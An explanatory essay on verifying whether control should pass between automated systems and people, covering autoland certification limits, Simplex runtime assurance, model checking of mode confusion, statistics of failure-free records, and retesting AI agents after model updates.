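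Most tests cover detection and transfer, because engineers can set a pass mark for each, such as an alarm within one second and a pilot in control within five. The FDA's request for evidence that clinicians can step in calls for this kind of test. Engineers rarely test whether control passes in the right direction, because they assume the specification is right about that. If the specification is "hand over to the driver when the camera fails", testers check that the car does so. To test whether the driver should take over, they would have to disable the handoff in bad conditions, which would be reckless on a real road and would take extra work even in a simulator.

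### The same scenarios with and without the handoff

A controlled comparison tests direction most directly:

1. Collect scenarios in roughly the proportions in which they occur, including ordinary ones that set off the trigger by mistake.
2. Run each scenario with the handoff working, then again from the same starting point with the giver keeping control.
3. Score both runs by the harm done by the end of the task, whether or not the handoff met its specification.
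4. Compare the totals, then compare each kind of scenario separately.

Researchers can test both versions of a software system under exactly the same gusts and traffic. If the test involves people, researchers have to assign different people at random to each version, because the same failure cannot surprise a person twice. Banik and Hovakimyan's quadrotor simulation included runs without switching, which showed that one switching rule did worse than never switching.

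Suppose engineers test a car that hands control to its driver when its software classifies the camera as degraded. The specification requires an alarm within one second and a driver in control within eight. The handoff meets both requirements in all 1,000 simulated episodes in which the trigger fires.

| Why the trigger fired | Episodes | Collisions if the car keeps control | Collisions with the handoff |
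|---|---|---|---|
| Mud on the camera | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Heavy rain | 300 | 6 | 15 |
| False alarm | 600 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **16** | **21** |

The handoff always works as specified, but it raises the number of collisions from 16 to 21 because rain impairs the driver as well as the camera, and a few drivers react badly to a false alarm. Even without false alarms, the handoff would raise collisions to 18. The best design hands over only when the camera is muddy, which reduces collisions to nine. A team that had tested only muddy cameras would have reported that the handoff cut collisions by 70%.

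The test should also include episodes in which the trigger doesn't fire. Drivers who count on an alarm may watch the road less, which can cause collisions even on trips without a handoff. If drivers behaved the same way in both versions, these episodes would add the same number of collisions to each.

In a real experiment, a difference between 16 and 21 collisions could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1.6% and 2.1%, researchers would need about 11,000 episodes of each version. That is too many for volunteers to drive, so researchers may have to replace most of the drivers with a computer model built from a few real ones. The result then depends on how well the model reproduces a startled driver's reactions.

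### How regulators certify autoland

Aviation regulators are unusual in writing the direction in which control should pass into their rules. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems*, a guidance document for manufacturers, specifies that the comparison is with a conventional manual landing by a pilot who can see the runway. An autopilot in fog therefore has to be at least as safe as a pilot in clear weather. Since pilots land less safely in fog, an autopilot that meets this standard is safer than a pilot there, and no one has to test pilots in fog to establish this.

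Both regulators also apply their limits to automatic landings alone, so manufacturers are not allowed to average bad touchdowns over all landings. Suppose crews use autoland for one landing in 100, and it touches down badly once in 10,000 attempts. Averaging over all landings would make the rate look 100 times lower, at one in a million.

The table gives the highest acceptable probability per landing of each kind of bad touchdown. The FAA and EASA both use the figures in the middle column, and the figures in the last column are EASA's.

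| Bad touchdown | All conditions vary as expected | One condition stays at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 200 feet past the runway threshold | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Too far along the runway | 1 in 1 million (beyond 2,700 feet) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 3,000 feet) |
| Outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hard enough to reach the structure's design limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
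| Banked so far that a wingtip or engine hits the ground | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

If the condition at its worst is the wind, EASA adjusts the limit for how often such winds occur.

Nobody can count one-in-a-million events in test flights. EASA notes that manufacturers have typically flown about 100 test landings. The flights validate a simulator, which then supplies the statistics:

1. Test pilots make the landings in an instrumented aircraft, in winds as close as possible to the intended limit. If strong enough winds don't turn up, both regulators can accept four landings in at least 80% of the limit wind, though EASA also wants evidence that the system had capacity to spare.
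2. Engineers reproduce the flights in the simulator and compare the aircraft's path and touchdown points with the recordings.
3. They simulate many more landings, drawing the wind, turbulence, weight, balance, approach speed and errors in the radio beam at random from set distributions.
4. They estimate how often the aircraft would exceed each limit.

The FAA also wants simulations of uneven terrain, such as a 20-foot sea wall just before the runway, because a radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below the aircraft.

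According to Ouellette's *Using Importance Sampling Monte Carlo to Analyze Aircraft Takeoff and Landing* (2025), a good estimate of a probability *P* takes roughly 10 ÷ *P* random runs, or ten million simulated landings for a one-in-a-million risk. *Importance sampling* reduces that number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each of those runs less weight. Suppose a violent gust hits one landing in 10,000, so that ordinary sampling would include about one such gust in 10,000 runs. Engineers could instead include it in 1,000 of the 10,000 runs. Because that is 1,000 times too often, they would count each of those runs as one-thousandth of a run. If ten of them end badly, the estimated risk from such gusts is 10 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.

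Ouellette used this method to study takeoffs and landings of NASA's X-59 supersonic research aircraft, with 2,000 combinations of values for about 130 uncertain quantities. The method can badly underestimate a risk if engineers push the sampling too far towards the extremes, because too few runs then fall near the edge of the dangerous region.

More simulation runs cannot correct a wrong input distribution. One of the three wind models in the FAA's guidance is based on only about 2,000 landings by UK airlines. A sample of that size has an 82% chance of missing a wind that occurs in one landing in 10,000. Wind limits reduce this problem by ruling out autoland in the strongest reported winds, but the wind can change between the report and touchdown.

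Equipment failures need a separate calculation. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires the total loss of a fail-operational landing system below the alert height to be "extremely remote". This is much easier to meet because the time involved is short. The FAA measures it from a height of 200 feet for such systems, which is about 16 seconds before touchdown at 140 knots. A part that fails once in 10,000 hours has less than one chance in two million of failing in those 16 seconds. The short time doesn't make it less likely that a hidden fault was already present, so manufacturers have to look for those as well.

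The certificate still depends on pilots respecting the limits and responding as the safety analysis expects. The FAA therefore has manufacturers list the crew actions their analysis relies on, which must be consistent with what pilots did in the tests. Boeing, for example, assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds. That response belongs on such a list and needs a realistic test.

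### Tests that surprise people

When a person receives control, the test also has to measure how well that person performs. For landings by hand with a head-up display, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, by pilots with varied experience. Failures should come without warning, and the pilots should not have had special recent practice at handling them. The pilots should also get a break after about ten approaches in a row.

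When a head-up display is the backup for an autopilot, the FAA asks manufacturers to demonstrate that the pilot can take over when they see nothing outside, when they see the runway, and when they see the runway somewhere other than where the instruments indicate. The third situation tests whether the pilot can decide which information to trust, as the crew had to in Singapore when the localizer beam became unreliable. The demonstration should also allow a realistic delay before the pilot responds.

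For head-up displays, EASA accepts an alternative test of 80 simulated approaches in limiting winds from eight directions. Pilots may go around in up to 16 of them (20%). It makes sense to tolerate some go-arounds because they are usually safe, although an aircraft short of fuel cannot keep going around.

Pilots expect something to break in a simulator, so even an unannounced failure surprises them less there than it would in service. Trainers can reduce this difference by hiding one failure among several routine sessions and giving some crews no failure at all. Anthropic did something similar in its study of permission prompts, where testers didn't know what was being measured. If they had known, they would probably have blocked far more of the dangerous commands.

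An unannounced simulator trial can also test which way control should pass. When the autopilot develops a fault, half the crews, chosen at random, could receive control at once. For the other half, a simpler automatic mode would first hold the aircraft steady for 30 seconds. The trial would compare how many crews in each group stall or end up far from their assigned altitude. This would settle the question that Air France 447 left open, at least for pilots and faults like those in the trial.

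### A simple controller behind a complex one

Testing can never cover everything a complex controller might do. *Runtime assurance* avoids the need to by checking the system while it operates and stepping in when necessary. Its best-known form is the *Simplex* design, which engineers originally proposed for trying out new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

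- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can prove safe
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers can verify
- a monitor, which passes control to the simple controller when the system approaches a dangerous boundary.

The lecture slides *Using simplicity to control complexity* give the Boeing 777 as an example. The plane's flight-control software has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary controller based on the older 747's.

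The monitor has to act before the system reaches the danger itself. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but a collision is already inevitable. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term *recovery region* for the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. For a car heading towards a wall, a state is in this region if

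*v*² ≤ 2*ad*,

where *v* is the speed, *a* the braking rate and *d* the distance to the wall. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres first, so the monitor has to pass control to the simple controller at least 43 metres from the wall.

For complicated systems, engineers may not be able to calculate the whole recovery region in advance. Instead, the monitor can simulate the simple controller's manoeuvre from the current state many times a second, and switch to that controller while the manoeuvre still works. Auto GCAS does this with its roll and pull-up.

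The resulting proof applies whatever the complex controller does. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this controller can be a neural network or a person, and that engineers do not have to repeat the proof when it changes. But the proof depends on the equations matching the real system. The Beijing subway's emergency brakes, for example, came on early enough for dry rails but not for snow.

Handing control to a verified controller does not always improve the outcome. The simple controller can prevent a collision that the complex one would have caused, but it can also interrupt a complex controller that was about to turn away. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that a Simplex system gives the complex controller only as much freedom as engineers can prove safe. If engineers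 could prove only that the car stops within 60 metres, when it actually stops within 43, the monitor would take over 17 metres too early every time. The paper's design lets a mobile robot choose among several simple controllers according to the situation, which enlarges the area in which the complex one may operate.

Another approach does not require the backup controller to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16s flown by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

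Keeping a system safe can also stop it from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly concerned dangers such as collisions or leaving the road, and not whether the vehicle could still complete its journey. An ambulance that stops safely at every doubtful junction would pass a check for those dangers, even if the delays kept its patient from getting care in time.

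The developers of Auto GCAS gathered evidence about whether control passes the right way by measuring when pilots would have acted themselves. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they felt they had to, and then rated the recovery's timing and their own anxiety. The developers concluded that if the system waited until the last 1.5 seconds to recover, an alert pilot would already have acted. A pilot still diving at that point is therefore very likely to be doing worse than the system would.

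When a person gives up control, the proof assumes little about them except that they leave the system switched on. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. The proof does not work when a person receives control, because nobody can verify a person the way engineers verify a simple controller. This also affects the return of control. Some systems return it as soon as the danger has passed, which can cause rapid switching back and forth. Others wait for a separate condition, such as an operator confirming that the problem is over, which is safer if the person needs time to get ready.

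### Checking every combination of modes

A runtime monitor can pass control at the right moment and still leave the person unsure who has it. An automated system's *mode logic* is the set of rules that determine what it is doing and what makes it change. There are four possible combinations of the system's mode and the person's belief about it, and the two in which the belief is wrong are dangerous.

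| | Driver believes the car is steering | Driver believes they are steering |
|---|---|---|
| **The car is steering** | Safe | Both steer |
| **The car is not steering** | Nobody steers | Safe |

Engineers can search for the dangerous combinations with a *model checker*, a program that works through every state a design can reach. They describe the modes, the events that change them, and what the person believes after each observation or action. The program then either proves that these combinations cannot occur or lists the events that lead to one.

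Suppose a car has a single button that turns automatic steering on and off, and the system also turns itself off when lane markings disappear. A driver sees roadworks ahead and presses the button to take over, but the markings disappeared a fraction of a second earlier. Automatic steering was already off, so the press turns it back on, and the driver and the car both steer. If the system can also turn itself on when the markings return, a driver who presses the button to turn it on just after that can turn it off instead, leaving nobody steering.

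Test drivers might never press the button at exactly the wrong moment, but a model checker finds the problem because it tries every order of events, however unlikely. Separate "on" and "off" buttons would fix this problem. Model checking is most valuable for larger designs, since a system with 30 on-off settings has more than a billion combinations.

A proof that control passes the right way depends on what engineers assume about the driver. If they assume that drivers hear every chime, the checker may prove that the driver always knows whether the car is steering. Without that assumption, it will find a case in which the steering switches off, the driver misses the chime and nobody steers. Engineers can remove such assumptions one at a time to find out which alerts the design depends on, then test whether real drivers notice those alerts.

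The FAA's guidance includes several design rules to guard against confusion about control, though they are not formal proofs. The system must indicate when a mode has failed to engage if the pilot needs to know and has no other reliable way to tell. When an autopilot disconnects and the pilot has to take over at once, a light and a distinctive sound must announce it. The warning must last long enough for both pilots to recognise it, even if one of them disconnected the autopilot on purpose. Each pilot must be able to disengage the autopilot by pushing on the controls with one hand, but not so easily that it happens by accident.

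Formal checking does not test whether control passes in the right direction. A design that always gives control to the worse party and tells everyone it has done so would pass.

### What a record without failures can show

Real use avoids many of the assumptions behind simulators and proofs, but serious failures are too rare for a clean record to mean much at first. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which so good a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

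upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

The success of Garmin Autoland's one recorded activation, listed in the first row, adds very little evidence that the system is reliable. A system that failed 19 times in 20 would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding that day. The reasons for trusting Autoland come from its design and tests.

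Even a long record of success falls well short of showing that a system meets the certification limits. The European airline that Airbus cites made 725 automatic landings without significant consequences, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.41%, or about one in 240. If 59 crews each handle one surprise takeover correctly in a simulator, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 20.

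The formula also assumes that each use is independent and that future conditions resemble past ones. Fifty-nine landings in light wind do not show that the system would handle a gale. One hundred takeovers by the same two engineers are better evidence about those engineers than about the handoff.

A clean record after handoffs does not show that control passed the right way, because the party that gave up control might have done just as well. Comparing accident rates with and without handoffs can even suggest the wrong direction, since handoffs tend to happen in worse conditions. If robots hand over to people only in storms, the storms may explain why more accidents follow handoffs. Engineers can get a fairer comparison from cases close to the trigger. If a robot hands over when the wind reaches 30 knots, they could compare outcomes at 29 knots, when the robot keeps control, with outcomes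 at 31, when a person has control in almost the same conditions. This works only if nothing else changes at 30 knots, and it does not show who would do better at 50.

### Near misses

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they give engineers more data. But they can mislead when the two parties work with different safety margins. Auto GCAS is designed to act late, so many of its successful recoveries would count as near misses if a pilot had made them.

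A fair comparison needs to account for how often each party's near misses turn into accidents. Suppose that, in the same number of flights, pilots have 40 near misses for every 100 that a machine has. If one in 20 of the pilots' near misses ends in an accident and one in 200 of the machine's does, the pilots have four times as many accidents as the machine, even though a count of near misses alone would favour them.

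Reporting can bias the count too. A machine can log every close approach, while a signaller who corrects a mistake before anyone notices may not mention it. Engineers should therefore record the same measurements, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, whether the machine or the signaller has control.

Engineers can also use a recorded near miss to test which way control should pass. They can reproduce it in a simulator up to the handoff, then leave control where it was. For Heaton Norris, they could replay the signaller's workload and telephone calls with the interlocking still blocking the movement, and measure how long the trains would have waited. Even a large set of replays would leave out failures that nobody noticed.

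### When an AI model changes

A company can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, whereas an aircraft's autopilot may keep the same design for years. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid after a material change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the assumptions each AI component depends on and the requirements its output should meet. It also recommends numbering versions of these specifications and updating them when the model, its training data or its conditions of use change.

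When a model is updated, the new evidence needed depends on the model's role. If it is the complex controller in a Simplex design, the safety proof can still hold, provided that the monitor, the simple controller and the physical system stay the same. If the model is the one that receives control, engineers must retest its performance in degraded conditions. If the trigger relies on the model's reported confidence, they must also retest how well the trigger detects those conditions, because a reported 80% may correspond to a different accuracy in the new version.

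Verifying the direction means comparing the parties again in each case, because the one better suited to have control may have changed. Suppose a company's agent hands tasks to an engineer when its testing tool fails, but carries on when it meets an unfamiliar file format. The two problems are equally common.

| Problem | Engineer's error rate | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
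| Testing tool has failed | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Unfamiliar file format | 10% | 8% | 14% |

The old rule was right for the old model, and gave a combined error rate of 9%. The new model is better on average, with an error rate of 10% instead of 14%. But if the company keeps the old rule, the combined error rate rises to 12%, because the agent now keeps the cases it handles badly and hands over the ones it handles well. Reversing the rule lowers the combined rate to 8%. If the company had tested only the model's average performance, it would have approved the update without learning that both handoffs now go the wrong way.

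The company can catch this by keeping its degraded scenarios and running them with and without the handoff before each release. It should withhold some of them from anyone who trains the model, because a model trained on them may do better there than in real work. It can then introduce the new version on a small share of tasks and compare the results. Testing through real use alone would be too slow. If the company replaces the model every month and the agent hands over 50 times a month, even a month without failures leaves an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, and the count has to start again with the next model.

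The engineer's column can also go out of date. If a better model hands over one-fifth as often, the engineer gets one-fifth of the practice, and an error rate that was 10% last year may now be 15%. The company therefore has to retest the engineer as well as the model.
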